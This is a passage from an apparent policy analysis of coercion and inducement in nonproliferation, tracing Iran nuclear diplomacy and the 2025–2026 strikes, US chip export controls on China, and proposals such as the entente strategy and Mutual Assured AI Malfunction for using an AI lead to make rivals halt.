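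Trump's objections had some substance, since the limits on centrifuges and stockpiles would expire and the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Two weeks after the United States left the deal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, including that Iran end all enrichment, stop supporting those groups and withdraw from Syria. Pauly warns against attaching so many demands to one set of sanctions, and in this case it meant that Iran would have gained nothing by conceding on enrichment alone.

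American sanctions drove Iran's oil exports well below their 2013 level. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year while European governments tried to keep some trade going, then broke them step by step. It passed the stockpile limit in July 2019 and reached 20% enrichment in January 2021. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

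President Biden's administration tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran had complied once and sanctions had returned anyway, so a central Iranian demand was a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again under a later president. Biden could not legally give one. The talks failed partly for this reason and partly because of other disputes, including an IAEA investigation into old undeclared uranium. Iran had also learned to keep more of its program as insurance, which made any later deal worth less to Washington.

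### The 60-day deadline of 2025

In March 2025 Trump, in his second term, wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks and reportedly giving him two months to make a deal. At the end of the month he said publicly that if Iran refused, "there will be bombing". This was one of the few full ultimatums in the history of nuclear diplomacy.

The weakest part of the American demand in 2025 was its inconsistency about what Iran had to do. Talks began on 12 April with Oman as mediator. Two days later Steve Witkoff, the chief American negotiator, suggested that Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67%, as under the 2015 deal. The next day he said Iran must eliminate its enrichment program. Iran answered that it would discuss limits but would not give up enrichment. Meanwhile, its stock of uranium enriched to 60% rose from 275 kg in February to 441 kg by 13 June.

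Five rounds of talks produced no agreement, and the two sides had scheduled a sixth for 15 June. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day, and Trump wrote that the 60-day deadline he had given Iran had expired the day before.

On 22 June American bombers dropped the country's heaviest conventional bombs on the underground plants at Natanz and Fordow, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. In an early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear work back by only a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

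The strikes made future American threats more credible. But Israel attacked two days before Iran was next due to meet the Americans, and the United States then joined the attack. A target in that position has reason to doubt that it is safe from attack even while it negotiates.

Nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60%. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, judged in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that it had probably survived. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency had already decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

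Britain, France and Germany had until October 2025 to use their power to bring back UN sanctions on Iran. They began the 30-day process on 28 August and offered to delay it if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could restart. The three governments did not think this was enough, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran called the move void. It never carried out the Cairo agreement and formally ended it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran.

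The UN penalty worked as its designers had intended, but it did not bring the inspectors back. By September, Iran had already been bombed and spent years under American sanctions, so the UN measures added relatively little.

Iran did let inspectors into sites that the bombs had missed, and by late February 2026 they had visited all of them except an early construction project with no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran told the agency that removing the threat of attack would "create the necessary conditions for further cooperation". Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that Iran's legal duties did not depend on whether it felt threatened.

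### The war of 2026

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters, and the United States began its largest military buildup in the region since 2003. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Oman mediating. Oman's foreign minister reported "substantial progress" after the second meeting and announced technical talks for 2 March. Trump told reporters he was "not happy" with the way Iran was negotiating, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*.

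The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after the Geneva meeting, and killed Khamenei (Davenport 2026, *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*). American aims at the start of the war included changing Iran's regime, the hardest kind of demand on Alexander George's scale. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

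Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, pointed out that the United States had now bombed Iran twice during nuclear negotiations. A commentary carried by ArcaMax argued that American unreliability as a negotiator would now hurt any talks with North Korea. North Korea had shown little interest in disarming for years, so the effect there may be small, but the attacks gave its leaders another example to cite alongside Libya.

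Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. Axios' *READ* (2026) has the text as an American official read it to reporters. The two sides divided their obligations into things to do at once and things to settle in a final deal:

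| | At once | In a final deal, within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lift the blockade within 30 days, permit Iranian oil sales, release frozen funds, impose no new sanctions | End all sanctions, agree on a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion |
| Iran | Reopen the strait within 30 days, leave its nuclear program as it was | Dilute its enriched uranium at home under IAEA supervision, as a minimum, and settle the future of enrichment |

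Talks on the final deal could start only after the immediate steps had begun. Iran would therefore get money and oil sales before giving up any uranium, roughly the reverse of the order Baruch had wanted. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that members of both American parties called the memorandum a win for Iran. But Iran would also have given up its hold on the strait, its best source of leverage in the war.

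Each side promised not to use or threaten force, but Trump soon threatened to resume the attacks if Iran did not agree to a deal. The memorandum also called for the Security Council to endorse the final agreement in a binding resolution. The Council had also endorsed the 2015 deal, but the United States still withdrew from it.

The United States had by now softened its main demand. Trump suggested to the New York Times on 14 June that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban. Iran was open to a suspension but wanted a shorter one. The two sides also disagreed about the diluted uranium, which Iran wanted to keep and Trump apparently wanted shipped abroad.

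About two weeks after the announcement, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after further Iranian attacks on shipping, and the 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal.

### The position in late 2026

In September Iran offered to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks in return for sanctions relief, the release of its frozen assets and freedom to export oil. Washington refused. In October Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity and an end to its production of highly enriched uranium, a demand that again fell short of zero enrichment. Al-Monitor's *Trump offers Iran path to nuclear deal while keeping up military pressure* (2026) defended combining talks with threats, arguing that negotiations work best when both incentives and consequences are clear. After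 two bombing campaigns, Iran had much more reason to doubt the incentives than the consequences.

By November the main dispute was over who should move first. The Trump administration wanted nuclear concessions at the outset, whereas the June memorandum had left them for later, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said Iran would not negotiate until Washington met seven conditions. These included lifting sanctions, releasing frozen funds and paying compensation for the war, according to Benari's *Iran sends nuclear proposal to US, demands seven conditions be met* (2026). Yet Iran had sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar, so it was less rigid in private than Rezaei sounded.

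Esmail Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, said in an interview that Iran would not send its uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran Won't Budge on Keeping Its Uranium in the Country* (2026). Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called this a red line but thought "a fair solution" was possible. He wanted guarantees that Washington was serious and an agreement that would prevent further war. Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026) reported on 20 November that Trump had replied that Iran did not want a deal acceptable to him.

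The war had become a burden for Washington as well. The Pentagon put the military cost at $48.3 billion by November. The Republicans lost control of Congress that month, and Vance blamed the war. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to turn to domestic issues. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) judged that Trump was unlikely to pursue an agreement or to escalate. Schelling's point that a coercer must be able to withstand its own pressure applies here, because every month of the blockade and the closed strait hurt American voters too.

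On 5 December Araghchi told a conference in Qatar that Iran's proposal to reopen the strait and cease hostilities still stood and that the June memorandum could serve as a basis for talks. The same day an Iranian naval commander said the strait remained closed, promised to break the American blockade, and said traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported both men's statements. The next day Araghchi said Washington would have to rebuild trust and abandon economic pressure and military coercion, according to state-run Press TV's *Araghchi* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two countries were still exchanging limited strikes.

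### What force achieved, and what it cost

Within days, bombing destroyed or badly damaged the plants at Natanz and Fordow, and Iranian officials said that enrichment had stopped as a result. More than twenty years of demands had not achieved this, and the bombing did so by denial rather than compellence. The strikes may also have made Iran more flexible. Before them Iran refused to stop enriching, and a year later it was willing to discuss a suspension. But Iran gives up much less by suspending enrichment when most of its known centrifuges no longer work, so the concession was smaller than it looks.

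Military force did not remove Iran's enriched uranium. Al-Monitor reported that Iran could make as many as 11 bombs from the 441 kg if it enriched the material further. Most of it is thought to be in tunnels at Isfahan. Esmail Kowsari, an Iranian lawmaker, said that the 2025 attacks had damaged neither this uranium nor the centrifuges. He had reason to play down the damage, and other Iranian officials contradicted his claim about the centrifuges, but his claim about the uranium is more plausible.

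Before the attacks, inspectors knew the stockpile well. They had verified 432.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency aims to detect within a month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. By December 2026 it had not checked Iran's stockpile for almost 18 months and could not give its size, makeup or location. It had seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. After the attacks of February 2026, even visits to undamaged sites stopped, apart from an inspection of the Bushehr power station in June.

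Inspectors had planned to visit Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but Israel attacked that day and they have never seen it. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The attacks explain only part of the loss. Iran had cut off inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, during the breakdown that followed the American withdrawal, so nobody had a reliable count of its centrifuges even before the bombing. Iran also chose to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites, in breach of its obligations. Baghaei said the IAEA had no procedure for inspecting damaged facilities, but the Cairo agreement had supplied one and Iran dropped it. A more convincing reason is that Israel and the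 United States could use an accurate account of the surviving uranium to choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe saw the same danger for the Soviet Union in Baruch's survey.

The loss of inspections makes a later bargain harder to enforce. If Iran handed over 350 kg of its uranium enriched to 60%, it could say that the other 91 kg lay under rubble, and inspectors might spend years checking whether that was true. A state that attacked a rival's data centers would probably find it even harder to enforce a later bargain, because trained models are easy to copy.

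## American chip controls on China

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit Chinese developers' access to compute, though it is not known to have told China to stop building frontier AI. Its export controls cover advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and, since 19 November 2026, chips in data centers abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

### What the controls cover

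Exporters need a license to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department by default denies licenses for the best of these chips. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

Limits on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to produce its own chips. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) explains that only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. China cannot legally buy these machines and struggles to make advanced chips in quantity without them.

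Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they could not import, because American export law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), addresses this by requiring exporters to get a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with significant compute. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

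That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, those chips would take roughly ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, so the rule restricts far more than frontier training.

The main steps since 2022 were:

- October 2022: The Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment, as Converge Digest summarized its announcement.
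- October 2023: The department widened the range of restricted chips. It dropped a test based on how fast chips exchange data, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*, because sellers could pass that test by lowering the speed.
- December 2024: The department tightened the rules on chips and machines again and put 140 more companies and organizations on its blacklist, the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.
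- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up worldwide chip licensing and controls on some trained models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework.
- April to July 2025: Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and then said it would allow them.
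- September to November 2025: The department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, then suspended this "Affiliates Rule" after six weeks.
- January 2026: The department moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026).
- November 2026: The department adopted the data center rule, required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repealed the 2025 framework.

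### Denial or compellence

None of these rules appears to specify anything China could do to get them lifted. The November rule's stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. In a 2023 piece for CNAS, a Washington research group, analyst Emily Kilcrease said the October 2023 rules were intended to slow China's growth in chips, supercomputing and AI. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* interpreted the 2022 controls as an attempt to strangle China's AI industry. The United States can pursue all these aims without China agreeing to anything, so the controls are a form of denial.

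The controls would still apply if every Chinese laboratory stopped frontier training, so China would gain no relief from them by stopping. This is the case in the earlier inequality where p and q are both 1.

Unlike a demand to halt, chip controls don't require Beijing to believe Washington's promises or admit inspectors. But they can only make a program slower and more expensive, and a determined government can keep going with fewer chips.

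The November rule gives an ultimatum to data centers rather than to China. Those already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and stricter licensing. The closest thing to an offer for Chinese companies is an exemption that lets them rent chips without the new license for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. The rule offers China no relief in return for limiting its AI development.

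China's foreign ministry nevertheless called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The controls do put pressure on China, but they are not compellence because they come without a demand.

Washington has twice loosened the chip controls without asking for any limit on Chinese AI. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that allowing H20 sales was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. The H200 rule of January 2026 sets many conditions for exporters and buyers, but none limits what China may train. Exporters must show that American customers have enough supply, ship no more than half as many chips to China as to American customers, and have a laboratory in the United States test the chips. Buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

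### What effect they have had

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, but Chinese models are only months behind. The controls have probably helped widen the gap in compute, though American companies also have far more money to spend. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them, so the gap in models doesn't measure the effect of the controls.

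Chinese chip output remains small. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were probably produced in about a hundred times the quantity. Those figures imply a ratio of about 400 to one, compared with 25 to one in the Huawei estimate for 2026. The two comparisons cover different companies and years, but the difference is large enough to treat both as rough.

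Chinese manufacturers have also done better than American officials expected. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although the controls were meant to stop China at 14 to 16 nanometers (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls this the most dramatic example of Washington underestimating China's ability to get around technical limits.

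Smuggling is another way around the controls. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

Renting compute was easier and often legal. The Chinese company iFlyTek was already renting Nvidia chips through third parties before the 2023 update, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. By 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their main models in Southeast Asian data centers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate had not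 passed it by May, and the department then issued a rule under its existing powers over hardware. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about earlier data center deals legally contestable.

Leading Chinese laboratories name scarce compute as a chief constraint and blame the American controls for it, according to Anthropic. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Executives who want more chips have reason to stress the shortage, and Chinese officials who call the controls futile have reason to play it down. The executives are probably closer to the truth, because their companies have worked so hard to get American chips.

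Anthropic's view that loopholes and distillation keep Chinese models close is plausible but hard to test, since a narrow gap can always be blamed on a remaining loophole. The November rule partly tests this view. If rented compute was keeping Chinese laboratories close and the rule cuts it off, they should fall further behind in 2027. The January rule has the opposite effect because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out, H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

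### Beijing's countermeasures

China quickly answered the December 2024 update to American chip controls with limits on mineral exports, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). It banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also stopped, in principle, all dual-use exports to the United States related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials.

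China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets, had more effect. China introduced controls on some of these metals in April 2025. In October, within two weeks of the American Affiliates Rule, it greatly expanded the controls (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then reached a trade truce, and in November each government suspended its new measure for a year.

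In November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027. The American notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), does not mention an exchange, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects it to the truce. China's rare-earth controls have therefore worked more like compellence than the American chip controls have. Washington suspended a rule and got relief in return, but China did not get the older chip controls lifted.

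The data center rule came a week after the truce was extended. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and it promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, but did not resolve the dispute over AI chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

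Five days later China nevertheless extended another concession, its suspension of the ban on gallium and the other materials, until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. A researcher at a Chinese trade institute called the extension a sign of goodwill, but its short length also lets Beijing renew its threat to reimpose the ban every two months.

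If Washington threatened to cut off more chips unless China halted frontier AI development, it would have to expect China to cut off minerals in return. Carrying out the threat would then hurt the United States more, so China would be less likely to believe it. The November rule also weakens coercive assurance, the promise that China would be spared if it complied, because Beijing saw Washington add a major restriction just after renewing a truce.

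### Whether controls save leverage or use it up

Anthropic's *2028* argues that stricter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would give Washington "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and other issues. Chhabra calls chipmaking machines the most durable leverage in the AI race, because they are very hard to copy and China can't simply smuggle or stockpile them as it can finished chips.

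Neither document offers terms on which the United States would relax the controls. Chhabra says the main question is how to keep China behind "for as long as possible". A government that never intends to sell the machines can't use them as a reward for good behavior. Chhabra's reason for distrusting such a trade is that China would honor an exchange of technology for minerals only until it could make everything itself.

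Critics worry that the controls will push China to replace its American suppliers. Rhodium Group, a research firm, described the October 2023 rules as a bet that time was on America's side even as China sped up its efforts to replace American technology. The controls give Chinese AI companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips even when Nvidia's are better, and those sales help pay for Huawei's next design. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed its sale again, which suggests that Beijing will sometimes accept a chip shortage to build up its own industry.

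Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency years before the controls, and that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. This is a good answer for the next year or two. If Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, access to American chips will be worth more to China in 2027 than it is now. The answer is less convincing over a decade, since China only has to work out once how to make the chipmaking machines. An American government that wants to trade the controls for limits on Chinese AI would do better to try while China still lacks a substitute.

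### What a conditional version would look like

Washington would have to say what China must do and what it would get in return. It could, for example, license a fixed number of H200s each quarter as long as inspectors confirmed that no Chinese developer had exceeded an agreed limit on training runs. The January 2026 rule already provides the licenses, a cap on volume and checks on users. It lacks a limit on China's AI development and a promise to keep approving sales while China observes that limit.

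However, chips are an awkward reward because they keep working for years after delivery. If China broke the agreement, it could still use the computing power they added. By contrast, North Korea burned the fuel oil it received under the Agreed Framework, so the United States could soon end the benefit by stopping deliveries. Chipmaking machines would be even harder to take back than chips.

Rented compute would be easier to withdraw. The United States could license data centers in Malaysia or Singapore to serve Chinese companies and revoke the licenses if China breached the AI limits. The November rule already provides for case-by-case review of such licenses. But China would depend on compute that Washington could cut off at any time, perhaps over Taiwan or trade, so it would want strong assurance that Washington would do so only after a breach of the AI limits.

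No such offer appears in the announced results of the two governments' AI talks or in reports of the Shenzhen meeting. The US government said in September that chip controls were not up for negotiation. An official could still have suggested such an offer privately. The Treasury would be well placed to do so because Secretary Bessent has taken part in the AI talks and his department helped write the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

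## Proposals to use an AI lead to make rivals stop

The American government has not publicly said what China could get in exchange for limiting its AI development. Several writers want the United States and its allies to get well ahead and then offer rivals a share of the benefits if they give up the contest. Other writers expect whichever state is behind to threaten the leader, whose projects it could sabotage.

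### Offers from a winning position

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the best-known proposals in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win", it should "offer a deal to China and other adversaries". Those states would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, the United States would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" and share the technology's peaceful benefits.

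Aschenbrenner thinks rivals would accept because they would know they had lost. He dismisses an earlier safety treaty as "fanciful", since a lead of a few months might be decisive and either side could break the treaty with a crash program. He wants a lead of about two years so that the United States has time to slow down for safety at critical moments. With a two-month lead, he says, it would have no margin. Public estimates for 2026 put Chinese models three to eight months behind, so the United States is probably still far from the position in which he would make the offer.

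Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share in the benefits of AI to any country that supports the coalition (the carrot). As more countries join, he expects the remaining adversaries to do better if they "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". He describes the plan as his current guess.

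Both men look to nuclear history for a precedent. Aschenbrenner cites the nonproliferation regime, in which states that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power. Amodei cites Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the Soviet Union and China keep their weapons. These precedents show how a leading state might win over countries that have not started, but they show little about how it could stop its main rival.

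Neither essay contains an ultimatum, sets a deadline, specifies what a rival must shut down or explains who would check that it had. The threat is implicit, because a rival that refused would face a much stronger opponent. Both plans also depend on the coalition continuing to build while its rivals give up.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", under which the first state to build superintelligence could "forcibly stop all other AI programs" by threatening or fighting a war. The paper classifies expert opinion and does not advocate this policy. According to the paper, some people who hold this view, including Aschenbrenner and Amodei, hope that diplomatic pressure from a strong position will be enough.

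RealClearWire's opinion article *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) argues instead that the United States should make sure nobody builds superintelligence, and that it could stop China or anyone else unilaterally if it had to. A rule that also binds the United States would be easier for China to accept than a one-sided halt. But if the United States is the only enforcer, China would still have to trust it to obey its own rule.

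The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences. It could harm those interests because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, essays promoting it give China and Russia a clear reason to fear an American project. Their example is Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when democracies had the upper hand. The Soviet Union ceased to exist that same year. Amodei also imagines AI systems that would help dissidents undermine repressive governments and that those governments could not block. Beijing could hardly reconcile this with a promise of noninterference.

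### Sabotage and the deterrence label

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that China would not wait for such an offer. In their view, a state will treat a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its own survival whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it, so each state will be ready to disable the other's projects. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

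Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks. A state would begin with espionage and then secretly degrade a rival's training runs, for example by having an insider tamper with the data. If that failed, it could openly attack power or cooling systems with cyberweapons, and as a last resort it could bomb data centers or threaten other targets. They doubt that the leader could protect itself. They estimate that a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

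The paper calls this arrangement deterrence and compares it to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. But deterrence aims to prevent something that hasn't begun, and the same paper says that several projects aiming at superintelligence are "already underway". A company running one of them can alarm a rival just by continuing. At some point the threat must make the company slow down or stop, which is compellence, though of the mildest kind on Alexander George's scale.

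The label could still apply if the demand forbade a specific future step. The obvious one is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. But laboratories hand over research to AI gradually, so a state might pass the forbidden point before its rival had decided where that point was.

Other parts of the proposal are compellence or denial, not deterrence on any reading. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections. This demand is compellent because it requires the target to open its data centers, which it would not otherwise do. An attack that wrecks a training run is denial.

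The MAIM label makes the arrangement sound more stable than it probably is. Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that mutual assured destruction depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a readiness to attack first. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He thinks neither would have good enough intelligence to justify a war, since there would be no obvious threshold for when to strike.

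Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a state needs only to spoil one important training run, which is much easier than destroying an industry. They cite Stuxnet, but Iran soon replaced the centrifuges that the worm wrecked. Such sabotage might delay a rival, but a state that wanted a lasting halt would have to keep doing it.

The historical examples cited for MAIM are weaker still. One is Bertrand Russell, who mostly advocated an ultimatum, and the other is the American plans of the 1960s to attack China's nuclear program. In both cases the United States decided to live with a rival's bomb. Both also involved a possible attack by a leading state on one that was behind, whereas MAIM depends largely on the trailing state being willing to attack the leader.

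### Delaney's estimate

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China makes the threats, though he says the logic applies to any pair of rivals.

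| Premise | Credence | Main reasons for | Main reasons against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow fast once AI automates AI research, and China would probably see this happening | Nuclear weapons might still protect China, and many influential people there doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence |
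| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation, might expect to catch up anyway, and would have no clear line at which to act |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Americans would rather avoid nuclear war than dominate the world, and China might limit its own AI too | Washington might think China was bluffing, or move its AI work to hardened or scattered sites |

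Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and the result would range from 15% if each were ten percentage points lower to 39% if each were ten points higher.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. But he defines the second premise as true only if attacks have already caused a delay of that length. The first two premises therefore give a 42% chance of the delay (denial), and the 25% is better understood as the chance that the United States also gives in (compellence). Neither number includes the possibility that the threat alone persuades the United States not to race, although Delaney thinks this could happen.

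Delaney also considers what would make the United States more willing to back down. He expects Washington would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while expanding its own. But a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself, which would make a negotiated slowdown easier. The same reasoning applies to China if the United States demands a halt while American companies carry on.

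Some of Delaney's arguments about unclear limits also apply to a demand from the leading state. The target state can increase its computing power and the size of its training runs in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. But a threat can work without a precise line. Delaney's example is that Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but would probably intrude more if it knew that none would. Such ambiguity may discourage a state from going too far, but it is less useful for making a state stop, because a government that wants to comply has to know what to switch off.

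### Whether a lead could overcome nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner claims that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear power. He says better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with perhaps 20 to 30 years' technological advantage lost 292 people and killed 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and in a nuclear war even the few weapons that get through may destroy whole cities.

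Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has 500 warheads and a surprise attack disables 98% of them, leaving ten. If missile defenses stop 90% of those, one still gets through. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States is unwilling to risk even one major city in a war with China that it might otherwise win. Its leaders would also need to know before attacking that the new weapons would work this well, and they could not rehearse the attack against China's real forces.

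Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence might fail to disarm a nuclear rival. Governments can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks, which protects those systems from most cyberattacks. Some of the small drones sent to block missile launchers across a country would probably fail, and China might still be able to launch dozens of warheads.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also consider it unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. They cite work by Coates, by Mitre and colleagues, and by Winter-Levy and Lalwani for the view that a state would have to meet demanding technical conditions to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. Coates concludes that powerful AI alone would probably not be enough. Nobody can settle the argument, because the technology doesn't exist. But coercion requires the rival to believe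 the threat, and a rival with hundreds of warheads has good reason to doubt it.

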